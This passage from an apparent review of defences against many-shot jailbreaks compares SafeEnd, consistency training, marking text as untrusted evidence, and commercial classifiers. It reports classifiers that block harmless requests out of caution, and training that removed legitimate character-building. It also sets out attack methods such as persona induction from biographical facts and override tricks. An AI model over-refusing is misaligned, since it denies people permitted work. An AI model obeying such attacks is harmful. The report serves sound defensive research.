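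The theory behind SafeEnd doesn't explain the effect of position either. Attention heads carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an example added after the harmful request can't change how the model represents that request. This contradicts the theory's account, in which the example moves the representation back towards refusal. SafeEnd must work by influencing the reply as the model writes it. The model isn't just copying the last answer it saw, or it would refuse far more harmless requests.

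SafeEnd probably works through in-context learning, because the model has to apply an example refusal of one request to a different request. If so, a developer who disabled in-context learning would lose this defence. A written warning in the same position would not depend on examples and might work equally well, but the comparison did not include one.

All four attacks in the table also predate SafeEnd. An attacker who knew about the fixed example could tell the model to ignore the last exchange, or present it as part of a game. The results may therefore overstate how well SafeEnd would resist attackers who had studied it.

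### Training for consistent behaviour

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a manipulated prompt as it would to the same prompt without the manipulation. In June 2026, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* applied it to the attack in which harmless biographical facts lead a model to take on someone's character. The researchers put facts about Hitler before a question and trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to match its response to the question alone. They used 200 such prompts and 200 ordinary instructions.

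The trial compared four versions of the defence. One matched the model's written answers, and the others matched its internal representations, its attention patterns or the activity in its feed-forward blocks. The test covered 24 harmful characters and 20 harmless ones, of which only Hitler had appeared in the training. The table shows how often the model adopted a character after being given 32 facts, and the model's average alignment score out of 100.

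| What the training matched | Harmful characters adopted | Alignment score | Harmless characters adopted | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| Written answers | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Internal representations | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |
| Attention patterns | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| Feed-forward activity | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |

Of the defences in this section, matching written answers comes closest to disabling a form of in-context learning. The model stopped inferring any character from facts, including Einstein and Gandhi as well as villains. Training on facts about Gandhi instead of Hitler had the same effect. Losing this ability would be acceptable for most services, but it would matter to someone who builds characters for games or teaching from lists of facts.

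None of the four versions stopped the attack when the researchers put the facts after the question instead of before it. The model had apparently learned to disregard facts that came before the question, but could still infer a character from facts placed elsewhere. A defence that removed this ability should work wherever the examples appear. The test was also small, with four questions for each character and three answers to each question.

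Consistency training can weaken other protections. In another experiment, the researchers trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Its signs of frustration almost disappeared, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Training it to match written answers on jailbreak prompts left the jailbreak success rate almost unchanged at 51%.

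Nobody appears to have applied the method to many-shot jailbreaks, although adapting it would be simple. A developer would train the model to answer a request the same way whether it follows hundreds of harmful examples or none. This would resemble Ackerman and Panickssery's training, but with the model's own answers in place of prepared refusals. Like the defence against biographical facts, it might work only for the positions and formats that appeared in training.

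### Marking text as evidence

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues tested a defence that specifies how the model should treat part of its prompt. They put eight harmful answers about money or sport into a user's message, with an instruction to continue in the same style. In some prompts, they made the instruction appear to come from a higher authority. They ran each prompt twice on Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing only whether a system message described the block of text as untrusted evidence.

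Without the system message, Gemini gave misaligned answers to between 40.0% and 56.2% of unrelated questions, depending on the subject and the type of instruction. With the message, none of the 105 answers in each of the four tests was misaligned. A human rater checked a sample and judged more of the answers given without the message to be misaligned than the AI judge had, and none of those given with it.

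Gemini could still use the marked text. When the researchers hid a code in it and asked for the code, Gemini found it in all 64 attempts in every defended version. In one undefended version, an attack that tried to make Gemini report the code as invalid cut this to 15 out of 64, so protecting Gemini from the text's instructions also made it better at reading the text.

The distinction also reduced unsafe answers in a system that searched a collection of documents, half of them harmful. When the prompt presented the search results as evidence, 1.0% of answers about money and 2.6% of answers about sport were unsafe. When the prompt presented the same documents with an instruction to follow their approach, 18.8% and 54.5% were unsafe.

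This is close to the selective effect a defender would want from disabling in-context learning. The system message stopped Gemini from adopting a behaviour from one part of the prompt while still letting it use the facts there, and the developer can remove the message at any time. But this defence depends on the developer knowing which text not to trust. That is feasible for web pages and tool output, but harder when the user supplies the examples, because marking everything a user writes as evidence could also stop the model from following the user's legitimate examples.

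Liu and colleagues did not test attacks optimised against the message or spread over several turns, and eight examples are far fewer than a many-shot attack uses. The defence also could not have measurably improved GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which gave no misaligned answers without it.

### Measures in commercial use

Companies that run their own models can also check conversations using systems outside the model. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse, including attempted jailbreaks, and stop the main model from responding. The model's system card, a published report on its abilities and safety, also describes a safeguard that switches the conversation to an Opus model for requests about developing advanced language models.

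Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 block some harmless or borderline requests "out of an abundance of caution". They do this less often than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but they are still more likely to intervene than those on Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI similarly monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, which the company says takes significant computing power. This monitoring may be more relevant to goal drift than to jailbreaks, because it covers an agent's behaviour regardless of the cause. The security vendor NeuralTrust describes another safeguard, in two versions of GPT-5.6, that monitors the model's internal activity as it generates an answer. If harmful content seems likely, the system pauses the answer for a separate check.

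These statements concern misuse and misalignment in general, so they don't show how often a many-shot attack succeeds. Outside checks also leave the model's own exponent unchanged, but they have the advantage that they need not depend on it. A classifier that sees only the final request and the answer can't be influenced by the hundreds of examples, because it never reads them. One that reads the whole prompt might detect the attack more easily, but could itself be manipulated.

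A shorter context window would also stop many-shot attacks, but companies have been making context windows longer. Anthropic promotes Fable 5 as able to stay focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. As windows grow, a defence that only raises the intercept has to keep raising it.

### Comparing the defences

The table compares the defences by the tests that a disabled model would also have to pass.

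| Defence | Effect on the exponent | Collateral loss | What the developer needs | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacks of up to 10 examples | Almost none, tested up to 30 examples | Some general damage expected, little measured | The weights | Open to reversal |
| Training on attacks of up to 65 examples, with invented tags | Near zero on three of four test sets, up to 48 examples | Less popular style in long conversations | The weights | Open to reversal |
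| Stripping role tags | None in Claude 2.0, lower in Llama 3.1 8B | No separate test | Control of user input | Stays in place |
| Written warning | Unknown; 2% success at 205 examples | Unknown | Control of the prompt | Stays in place |
| SafeEnd | Unknown; about 4% success or less up to 256 examples | Very small on general tests | Control of the prompt | Stays in place |
| Consistency training on written answers | Unknown for jailbreaks; no characters adopted with up to 32 facts | Harmless characters lost too | The weights | Unknown |
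| Marking text as evidence | Unknown; tested with 8 examples | None when finding a code in the text | Control of the system prompt, and knowledge of which text to distrust | Stays in place |
| Classifiers and monitoring | None | Some harmless requests blocked; computing cost | Control of the service | Stays in place |

The last column should be read with caution. Fine-tuning can't delete a warning or a classifier, because neither is part of the model's weights, but it could make the model pay less attention to the warning. These studies did not test that. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that anyone with a model's weights can undo its safety training, but they did not measure how much fine-tuning it would take to undo the training in their study.

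When a developer publishes a model's weights, only the defences built into the weights go with them. Ackerman and Panickssery note that their fine-tuning can protect such a model even when the developer cannot strip the tags. Permanently disabling in-context learning would have the same advantage, so the most useful comparison for anyone considering it would be a test of long attacks on models fine-tuned with their method.
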